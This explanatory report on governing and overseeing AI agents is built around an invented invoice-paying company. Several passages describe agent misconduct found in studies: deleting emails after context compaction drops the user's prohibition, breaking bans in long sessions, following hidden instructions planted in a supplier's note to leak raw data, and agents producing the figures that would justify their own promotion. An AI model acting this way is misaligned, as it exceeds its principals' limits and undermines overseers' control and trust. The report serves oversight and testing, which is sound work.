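An agent can also lose instructions that still apply. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run approaches that limit, the software usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may leave out the user's prohibitions.

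Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox and asked it to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary produced by compaction had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when it has just read it.

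Across a wider set of tests, only 17 per cent of such constraints survived on average. Many of the summarising models were fairly small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. About one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

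Ordinary performance figures may not show this loss. GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software summarised the model's history at most twice or at least 15 times in a run. The model could reread its progress in its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. If the invented company tracks only how many invoices the agent finishes, it won't notice that the agent has forgotten about the builder.

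A reminder that the agent must repeat in every message also isn't a safe test of whether it still follows prohibitions, so the company has to test a prohibition directly. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that three of four models increasingly broke prohibitions in long conversations but kept performing required actions. At one point, Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number in every response but broke a ban on bullet points in 63 per cent of them.

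Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90 per cent of constraints during compaction by storing them separately and adding them back to each summary. Shorter runs would also help. The invoice agent could start afresh with each invoice and reread the standing instructions. For the builder, the head of accounts should put a hold in the payment system, where it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

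### What faithfulness and relevance scores miss

Many companies score their agents' answers automatically, as Cyber Sierra does. Definitions vary between tools, but two common scores work roughly like this:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports / all claims in the answer

context relevance = retrieved sentences that bear on the question / all retrieved sentences

Suppose someone asks for the cleaning firm's price in January, and the agent retrieves the old contract and answers that the price is €11,500 a month, before tax, payable within 30 days. The contract supports all three claims, so the faithfulness score is 100 per cent. If four of the five retrieved sentences concern price or payment, context relevance is 80 per cent. Both scores are high even though the old contract gives the wrong price.

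The correct answer could score worse. If a clerk had given the agent the new price and it answered €11,800, the retrieved contract would support only two of the three claims, and faithfulness would fall to 67 per cent. A team that adjusts its agent to raise this score may therefore make it rely more on old documents.

Context relevance also misses sources from the wrong case. A passage about insurance would score poorly, but a price clause from another cleaning firm's contract is on topic and scores well. The two scores help catch invented claims and off-topic searches. To catch the errors discussed here, the company needs a separate measure, such as the share of cited sources that were valid for the period and belonged to the right supplier.

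### Testing what has just changed

The most revealing test questions are those whose answers have recently changed. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to test customer-support agents. A company's rules change over six stages, and after each change the agent handles three kinds of ticket: some depend on a new rule, some on a changed rule and some on a rule that stayed the same. The last kind shows whether the update broke something that used to work. Many tickets come in pairs with the same opening message but different details and outcomes, so an agent that guesses a standard answer gets at least one ticket in each pair wrong.

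In more than 15,000 conversations, most failures occurred even though the agent already had the rule it needed, so confirming that the new policy is in the index is not enough. Agents that worked from compiled notes handled changed rules far better than agents that searched the raw documents, and cost half as much to run.

After the cleaning firm's price change, the company could run four invoices through a test copy of the system:

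- January's cleaning at €11,800, which the agent should accept.
- January's cleaning at €12,000, which it should hold.
- December's cleaning at €11,500, arriving in January, which it should accept.
- An invoice from a supplier whose contract did not change, which it should treat as before.

A fifth test could pair the first invoice with a message that assumes the old price, to see whether the agent accepts that assumption. The set takes minutes, and the company can generate it whenever someone files a new price. Changes to the model, tools or instructions need separate tests.

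Reviewers should also check a sample of real invoices, drawn from suppliers whose contracts changed in the past 30 days, because the index can be out of date only for contracts that have changed since its last refresh. With a monthly refresh and one change per contract a year, about 4 per cent of all invoices are based on an old contract, so a random sample of 50 would include about two. About 8 per cent of contracts change in any 30 days, and on an average day the index still holds the old version of about half of those. Fifty invoices from suppliers with recent changes would therefore include about 25 based on an old contract.

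The list of changed contracts has to come from the archive, and the reviewer has to open the original, because checking against the agent's index would repeat the agent's mistake. Price changes that nobody filed won't be in the archive either. To find those, the company still needs to check a small random sample by asking the buyer or the supplier which price applies.

### When the agent should stop and ask

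Agents seem to be bad at recognising when they lack information they need. Gaps in the written policy caused severe failures in every model that Devanathan and colleagues tested. In one part of their benchmark, they deleted decisive clauses from two rules, so the right response was to leave the affected fields alone or pass the ticket to a person rather than guess.

The rules for stopping should therefore be in the software wherever possible. The invoice agent should stop and ask in these situations:

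- No contract is valid for the period on the invoice.
- Two valid documents give different prices, and neither replaces the other.
- The invoice could belong to more than one supplier or contract.
- The only evidence for a price is the agent's memory or its own earlier work.
- The request assumes something that the current record contradicts.

Software can check the first four using dates, supplier numbers and links between documents. The fifth usually needs a language model to interpret the request, and results from Chao and colleagues suggest the model will miss many cases.

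*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a system asked which customers have both overdue invoices and unresolved support cases. Different databases may record the same customer differently. If a match is ambiguous, the system leaves that customer out of the query until someone clarifies the match, or it declines to answer. It also records the limitations it could not resolve, so the user does not mistake a partial list for a complete one.

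If 40 invoices a day lack a valid contract and the agent asks about each one, at three minutes per question, the clerks lose two hours a day. The agent should therefore ask once for each missing fact, not once for each invoice. The answer to a question such as "The cleaning firm's price on file ended on 31 December. It has billed €11,800 for January. Is there a newer agreement?" can settle every later invoice from that firm. The buyer should answer by filing the new agreement with its start and end dates. If she only types "yes, that's fine", the agent may store her reply as a permanent fact about the supplier, even though it will be out of date next year.

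## Reviewing oversight when the agent or the workflow changes

The invented company approved version 3.2 of its invoice agent for one task, paying suppliers. The approval covered version 14 of the agent's instructions, a named model, certain tools and permissions, and a contract archive to search. The company's tests covered that combination, so if it switches to another model in March, the results still describe the agent as it was in February. The World Economic Forum therefore wants companies to tie test evidence to one specific configuration and to record every material change as a new version.

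*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build and maintain agents, notes that the baseline for a release can include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies. The agent's task belongs in that baseline too. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that moves from editing and testing code to publishing it. Its mistakes can now affect other people, even though its model and tools are the same.

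Approvals can also outlast the situation in which someone gave them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 advisories about three agent products in use. In five of them, an approval had remained in effect after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. A company that updates its agent should therefore cancel any unused approvals given to the old version.

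### Which changes call for a review

IMDA lists technical, environmental, performance and regulatory triggers for a review. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as refined prompts, a full governance review for material changes such as a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. The table applies this scheme to the invoice agent. IMDA doesn't classify every event in the table, so some of the classifications are assumptions.

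| Event | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | Notes to clerks become shorter | Light |
| New business rule | Payment terms change from 30 to 45 days | Light |
| New business rule that widens authority | The agent may release larger payments | Full |
| Model update | The vendor replaces the language model | Full |
| New tool | The agent can search the web | Full |
| Worse results | Clerks correct 4 per cent of payments, up from 2 | Full; immediate if money has gone to a fraudster |
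| New legal duty | A law will require notice to suppliers who are individuals | Full, well before the duty starts |
| New task | A manager asks which freelance translators to rehire | Immediate |

A light review should still include tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that well-meant additions to prompts improved some behaviours but worsened others, including how well the model kept to a required output format. If a small edit shortens the invoice agent's notes so that they no longer mention unreadable contracts, the clerk loses their main warning.

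The change in the last row of the table is the hardest to notice because nobody announces it. The translator question needs no new software, since the agent can already read the contracts and past bills, but it may make the agent high-risk under the AI Act. Once a week, the company could compare the instructions in its traces with the list of approved tasks. An analyst can do this with counts by topic, without employees' names. Staff also need an easy way to propose a new task, or they will start using the agent for it without approval.

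Employees may also build their own agents. The World Economic Forum recommends a formal review once such an agent connects to company systems, operates across teams or takes consequential actions. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is developing a registry that tracks who owns each agent and what it does, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. A registry entry describing the invoice agent's job as "pays suppliers" would at least make the translator question easier to notice.

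Vendors can make unannounced changes too. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that providers update hosted models without changing the address customers use to reach them. They cite faults Anthropic reported in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests. In their own small test of Claude models, a piece of database code passed every check one day and failed one the next day, under the same model name. They suspect a silent change, but ordinary randomness could also explain the different results.

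The company should ask its vendor for a dated model version and advance notice of changes, and rerun its tests regularly even when nobody has reported a change. At PwC Singapore, the team that builds an internal report-drafting agent watches for model changes and manages the updates, so the employees who use the agent don't have to.

### Releasing a new version step by step

If the vendor offers a new model for the invoice agent, the company first freezes the candidate, meaning the new model and the exact instructions, tools and permissions it will use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that the candidate must not change itself during the trial, because the company would otherwise be watching a different agent from the one it tested.

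**Rerun fixed test cases.** The company keeps a set of old invoices with known answers, including past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running such a set after any change to the model or prompt templates and after major updates to the documents. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set, which shows how the agent copes with cases unlike the old ones. It also proposes a simple measure of change:

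drift = share of cases in which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

For invoices, the outcomes could be "pay", "hold" and "ask". Suppose the old version gets 190 of 200 test invoices right and the new one gets 193, correcting nine old mistakes but making six new ones. If the outcome differs in all 15 cases, drift is 7.5 per cent, and someone should read them. If the six new mistakes all involve unreadable contracts, the company should reject the update despite its higher score.

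The measure misses cases where both versions pay but the new one pays €12,000 instead of €11,500, so the company must also compare amounts. Chishti and colleagues also recommend a separate pass mark for each kind of risk. The company might accept a few needless questions to clerks but no payment to an unknown account.

A new version of an agent needs more than one pass through the tests. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the same run, partly because models vary and partly because the outside systems have changed. If the new version mishandles a certain invoice one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, and five runs will miss it 33 per cent of the time.

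**The new version then runs in shadow mode.** Both versions process the day's real invoices, but only the old one can act. The new version's payments and emails go to a file for comparison. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested this step on embodied agents, AI systems such as robots that act in a physical environment. Isolated tests found 60 per cent of the regressions detected, and shadow mode found the other 40 per cent. One type, unstable repeated attempts, appeared only in shadow mode. The split could be quite different for office agents. Shadow mode also can't show how clerks would respond to the new version's requests or what a supplier would reply to its emails.

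A **canary release** gives the new version to a few users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests sending it 5 to 10 per cent of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. For the invoice agent, 5 per cent over two days is only 100 invoices. A serious fault that affects one invoice in 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among them. Two days may be enough to find crashes and badly formatted output, but not rare payment errors.

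*Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be more suitable than a live trial for agents that change records. The company could therefore give the new version 50 invoices a day from experienced buyers and have a clerk approve every payment. At three minutes per payment, this would take the clerk two and a half hours a day.

Before a trial comparing the new version with the old one, the company decides what result will end the trial and who may stop it. For example, any clerk might be allowed to stop it after the agent proposes one payment to the wrong supplier. If the new version passes, the company gives it more invoices in stages. If it fails, the company restores the old version and then checks what the new one has already sent. The company should also ask the vendor in advance how long the old model will remain available.

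### GovTech's phased release of coding assistants

GovTech released two coding assistants, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, to its own staff in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. Before release, it tested the assistants for common failures and attacks and added technical controls. IMDA's case study describes three limits on the first phase. Only GovTech employees could use the assistants, because the agency could train this smaller group. They could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and gave less access to data. The assistants also could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

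During this phase, GovTech prepared the controls needed for the next one. It set up central logging and monitoring, tested a way to connect assistants to approved MCP servers from an isolated environment, and had testers attack the safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case in mid-2026, extends the assistants to developers in other government agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. Connections to outside tools roll out separately, first to GovTech's own developers, starting with the design tool Figma, and later to other agencies.

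An organisation can trace faults more easily if it adds new users and new tools at different times. If GovTech had given contractors the assistants and the new connections on the same day, it would have been harder to tell whether a leak came from untrained users or an unsafe tool.

The first phase also led GovTech to loosen some controls. Developers found the constant approval requests tiring, so they can now choose a sandbox in which the assistant runs some commands without asking. GovTech also dropped a complicated local setup that had discouraged people from using the approved route to outside tools. According to GovTech Singapore's *Building better, faster*, the tools engineers may use still depend on their role and on how sensitive the code is.

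The case study doesn't give incident figures or any test result that GovTech had to reach before the second phase. It is a good example of how to limit the damage from a release, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough to widen one.

### How much evidence justifies less oversight

Suppose the company wants to stop reviewing a certain group of payments. It checks n of them and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that the result can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is therefore the p for which:

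(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, p is roughly 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases checked, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Wrong payments at that rate, per 1,000 | Checking time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 50 | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 150 hours |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this formula to criticise the common rule that an agent gets more freedom after ten clean approvals. The 26 per cent in the first row means that ten cases are too few to distinguish a very good agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. It is not the probability that the next payment will be wrong.

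Most agents won't reach these numbers across all their work. The invented agent gets 20 payments in 1,000 wrong, so its chance of making 300 correct payments in a row is about 0.2 per cent. The company has to look for a narrower group, such as invoices from long-standing suppliers with readable contracts, and check payments from it. If the company tries 20 possible groups on the same data, one may pass by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method that tests several release rules together. The method selects the rule likely to automate the most work from those that keep errors among unreviewed answers below a set limit.

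The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and representative. Three hundred invoices from one supplier on one template are more like one test repeated 300 times than 300 separate tests. And the company must know when a payment was wrong. If clerks catch only half the errors, 300 apparently clean cases rule out a true failure rate above 2 per cent, not 1 per cent. Taneja and Weber point out that a record that includes only runs a person approved may reflect how well the reviewer filtered out bad ones. The company should therefore judge what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it, and count each correction as a failure.

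Taneja and Weber's own rule has another weakness. Because it resets the count to zero after each rejection, a company that waited long enough would eventually promote an unreliable agent. By their formula, an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time will reach 59 approvals in a row after 392 approvals on average. It is safer to fix the number of cases in advance and count every failure. One failure in 300, for example, gives an upper limit of about 1.6 per cent on the failure rate.

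**Rare cases need a separate count.** Suppose one invoice in 200 asks for payment to a new bank account, and the agent mishandles all of these and no others. Its overall failure rate is only 0.5 per cent, and a sample of 300 invoices has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. The company would learn almost nothing about how the agent handles new accounts from thousands of ordinary payments. It would have to collect or construct at least 59 new-account cases to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent on them.

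After a material change, the count of checked cases starts again, because the earlier cases were handled by what is in effect a different agent. Suppose the old version handled 3,000 payments without an error, and the new one gets 15 of its first 300 wrong. Combining the two records gives a failure rate of 0.45 per cent, but the new version fails 5 per cent of the time. The company can rebuild its evidence quite quickly by running the new version on archived invoices with known answers, provided nobody has used those invoices to tune it. But if the vendor changes the model every month, 150 hours of checking for each version may cost more than the reviews it would save.

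Even an error limit of 0.1 per cent allows one wrong payment a day if the agent handles 1,000 a day. Taneja and Weber argue that no clean record is long enough to earn an agent the right to take actions that nobody can undo. Their system never lets an agent earn the right to delete a code repository or change access permissions.

### Widening and narrowing the agent's authority

Loosening oversight of an agent should require evidence and a named person's approval, while tightening it should require neither. The World Economic Forum gives the decision to expand an agent's authority to the person accountable for the agent's risks. PegasusAI Studio, a system for running scientific computing jobs, still requires approval before it submits any job (*PegasusAI Studio*, 2026). Its developers would drop this requirement for a type of action only with evidence that the agent can perform it reliably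 without correction.

For the invoice agent, the rules could be:

- Loosen one type of action at a time, and leave everything else unchanged while the results come in.
- After loosening, keep checking a random 20 of the unreviewed payments each day.
- After one serious failure, require approval for that type of action from the same day.
- If at least 7 of the last 300 sampled payments are wrong, restore the previous level of review.

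Without the daily sample, the company would stop learning about the payments it no longer reviews. Sampling twenty payments a day gives 300 in three weeks. The threshold of seven failures assumes the company accepts a 1 per cent failure rate. At that rate, chance alone would produce seven or more failures in about 3 per cent of three-week periods, so the company would tighten oversight needlessly about once every two years.

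### Proposals that adjust limits automatically

Several recent proposals would have software adjust an agent's limits from its record. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested theirs, though only in simulation. At each check, the software calculates:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The method converts an agent's readiness score into one of six levels of authority. If the score falls by more than 0.10 between two checks, the agent's authority drops at once to the level the new score supports. To rise one level, the agent must score at least 0.05 above the next threshold on three checks in a row.

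The researchers compared this policy with one that needs three checks in either direction, using 100 simulated histories. After a sudden decline, their policy cut the agent's authority immediately, while the other took two checks longer. But when they spread the same decline over 5 to 20 checks, few single drops exceeded 0.10, so their policy rarely reacted. It left the agent with too much authority for about 16 to 19 of the 20 checks in the period, compared with about 10 under the other policy. A company that compares each week's error rate only with the previous week's would miss a gradual rise in the same way, so it should also compare each week's rate with the rate at the time of approval.

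Taneja and Weber, who work for Pheo, the company behind the system, tested whether the system blocks forbidden actions. An agent following 53 published sets of instructions attempted a forbidden action in 23 of them, and the system stopped it every time. They did not test whether agents that had earned more freedom used it safely.

Other proposals are still designs. Zhang and Zhang would have the user set a ceiling on the agent's authority when approving it. Below that ceiling, authority could be reduced freely but increased only on evidence, and no record, however good, could raise the ceiling. They prove that the agent can't exceed it if an independent monitor controls every relevant action, but they have not tried the design on a working agent. They also warn that agents often produce the test results and error rates that would justify their own promotion. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels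 for coding agents, with automatic demotion if, for instance, a model upgrade worsens results. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of growing autonomy. It illustrates them with a customer-service agent but states that the illustration is not an empirical evaluation.

Because there has been little testing, a company could let software tighten limits automatically but have a person make every decision to loosen them. The ceiling is worth adopting now because it doesn't depend on a score. The invoice agent would still be barred from changing a supplier's bank details, however good its record becomes.

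### Retiring an agent

An agent that nobody uses can still have a working login. The World Economic Forum treats retiring an agent as a controlled change in which the company revokes the agent's authority, removes its tools and credentials, closes its automated routes into other systems, and hands its tasks to a person or a successor.

To retire the invoice agent, the company would stop giving it new invoices and assign the unfinished ones to clerks. It would cancel the agent's logins and scheduled jobs, then try the old login to make sure it fails. Holds and exceptions need a new owner, or the next agent may pay the builder whose payment the head of accounts had stopped. The traces stay in the archive as long as the retention rules require, and the inventory lists the agent as retired. Someone should check for activity under the agent's identity after the next month-end, since a forgotten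 monthly job would not show up before then.

A replacement agent should start with its own tests and permissions. If the company copies the old agent's access rights to save time, it gives the new agent authority that was justified only by the old agent's performance.

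## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors, and testing whether they do

Approvals, alerts and sampled checks all depend on a person noticing mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to catch mistakes. If they are right, the clerk who checks the invented company's payments may be worse at it after a year than in her first month, and the company may not notice.

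### The argument and where it comes from

Mitchell and colleagues describe how human oversight of an agent declines. The agent produces more than its overseer can read, and asks for her permission so often that she approves out of habit. Because she only approves, she loses track of what the agent is doing and why. She also slowly loses the skill to recognise its mistakes, because she no longer does the work herself.

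They also warn that a feedback loop could develop, though they don't claim to have observed one. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making the next reviewer's job harder.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the core of this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they consider the human operator unreliable, she wrote, and then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Takeovers usually happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. She noted that former manual operators were running the automated plants of her day, and reported a concern that later generations would lack their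 skills. The invented company likewise has clerks who processed invoices by hand before it introduced the agent, but someone it hires next year will never have done so.

Bainbridge thought merely watching was no easier. She cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She adds that making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

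### Which steps rest on evidence about agents

The best-documented difficulty for reviewers is the volume of material. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have turned to what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

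Anthropic is not a typical employer, and a delay is only a problem if the work is urgent. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company that treats every waiting agent as a problem will push its reviewers to answer faster.

People also miss errors when they have time to look. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. In a later study, also with 12 people, the researchers tried a display that listed the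 task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Over repeated approvals, Anthropic's hired testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems between agents and people's files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the approval had been automatic. The paper attributes the automatic approvals to the hundreds of prompts per session that some users would otherwise face.

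Evidence about lost awareness is thinner. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a study in which software engineers engaged less as a task went on, but the study had only four participants. Most of what researchers know about this step comes from studies of older automation.

The claim about lost skill is the least certain. Bainbridge wrote about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who use AI in their work or studies, including initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity. An essay-writing study can't show whether a clerk forgets how to read a contract. It matters why a reviewer misses errors, because a break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, while someone who has lost the skill needs practice, and someone who never had it needs training.

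### What reviewers miss in experiments

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. For example, code that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

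Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but it was often general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. A useful test for the billing task would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence and missed what it meant.

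People's confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall catch rate is a poor predictor for other work, since rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task.

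Expertise protects reviewers less when they see the machine's answer first. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the system made only one suggestion per image and took no actions of its own.

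In a third experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 approval requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

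With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests. They still approved 24 per cent with the best display, which repeated the user's restriction and stated on the same screen that the file contained raw rows. They took 33 seconds with this display, up from 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so professionals might do better.

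### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

People who oversee agents for a living don't try to check everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers and distinguished four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance ("a priori control"), drafting a plan with the agent ("co-planning"), watching the run ("real-time monitoring") and checking the result ("post hoc review").

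The developers talked most about the last kind, and found it hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to make a very small change, something like adjusting a font size. Each time an agent fixes a problem, it may also change something else, so the developer has to review the code again.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and some took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed the output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

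Dhanorkar and colleagues don't consider these shortcuts lazy. Nobody can read everything an agent does, so people settle for a review that is good enough. But *Looks Fine to Me* shows how relying on tests can fail, because every hidden defect in that experiment had passed the supplied checks. The clerk takes a similar shortcut by trusting the green tick beside "contract check", which is reasonable only if somebody has established what the tick covers.

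The interviews can't show how common any of this is, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft and most had generous budgets and good tools. The researchers recorded what developers said they did and didn't measure how many errors each shortcut let through.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Many companies would look first at the override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change. Suppose the invented company's clerks review all 1,000 payments and override 2 per cent of them. That rate could arise in at least two very different situations.

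| Per 1,000 payments (assumed) | Good agent, perfect reviewers | Poor agent, poor reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments proposed | 20 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 100% | 20% |
| Payments overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong payments sent | 0 | 80 |

In general:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct proposals that they reject by mistake. The company observes only the override rate, which is not enough to determine all three. A fall in that rate is also ambiguous, since the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

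### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The company can measure the reviewers' catch rate, c, by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries". If the reviewers catch 30 of 40, their catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 86 per cent.

That interval is wide, but it rules out the poor reviewers in the table. The company can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors its clerks miss. If they rarely reject correct payments, a 2 per cent override rate and a 75 per cent catch rate imply that about 2.7 per cent of proposals are wrong (0.02 / 0.75). Out of 1,000 payments, about 27 would be wrong and the clerks would miss seven of them. Using the ends of the interval instead of 75 per cent gives between three and 13 missed errors.

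An overall catch rate can hide a weakness in catching one kind of error. Suppose 20 of the planted errors are wrong amounts and 20 are prices from the wrong contract. If the clerks catch all of the wrong amounts but only half of the wrong prices, the total is still 30 of 40. The company should therefore report the catch rate for each kind separately, although rates based on so few errors are imprecise. Catching 10 of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

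The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planted defects can overstate how many errors people detect. It also cites research on visual search, in which people are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. A test that puts 40 errors into one afternoon would probably overstate how many the clerks normally catch, because they would soon come to expect errors. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the agent has actually made, placed infrequently in ordinary work.

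Bainbridge gives another reason for restraint, warning that operators will stop trusting a system if the company artificially raises its failure rate to keep them alert. If the clerks review only the 100 riskiest payments a day, they already see about 14 real errors under the earlier assumptions. Adding two planted errors a day would raise the error rate only slightly, and the company would have the 40 planted errors it needs after four weeks.

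A planted error must never become a real payment. The company could work like this:

- Copy a real invoice, change one detail, and let the original go through the normal process.
- Give the copy a hidden test number, and have the payment system refuse to send anything with such a number, whatever the clerk decides.
- Try out that block before planting the first error.
- Have someone outside the accounts department keep the list and remove test items from the accounts and from the override rate.

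Planting errors involves some deception, and whether it is fair depends mostly on what staff know beforehand. The company should tell the clerks and their representatives that it will plant errors, roughly how often, and who will see the results. It needn't say which payments are tests. If a clerk misses a planted error, the company should tell them privately the same day and respond with help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. If bonuses depended on the results, clerks would learn to recognise test items, and the catch rate would no longer measure their ordinary work.

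The company also needs to count false alarms, because a clerk who rejects everything would catch all 40 errors. Hossain and colleagues accounted for this by reporting approvals of legitimate requests alongside approvals of forbidden ones. The company can have someone recheck a sample of the payments clerks rejected. The reconstruction test for traces instead measures whether people can work out what happened in a run once asked to.

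### What review times can and can't show

Planted errors take weeks to give a result, but review times are available every day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work is more complicated. A clerk who spends two minutes on a payment whether its contract is one page or 40 may not be reading the contracts.

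In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time presumably includes fixing the defect, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more. In the approval experiment, people with the best display were faster than people who saw the same facts in a chronological log, and they approved no more forbidden requests. So a drop in review times after a redesign can be a good sign.

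More detailed surveillance of reviewers may make oversight worse. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 62 per cent of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking during the pauses. A manager who mistook pauses for a lack of effort would be discouraging behaviour associated with fixing defects. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, and neither was a reliable sign of good oversight.

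The company probably learns more from whether the clerk opens the contract than from how long she takes. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, so the company's limits on using traces to appraise staff apply too. A worrying pattern is a reason to talk to the clerk or test her with planted errors.

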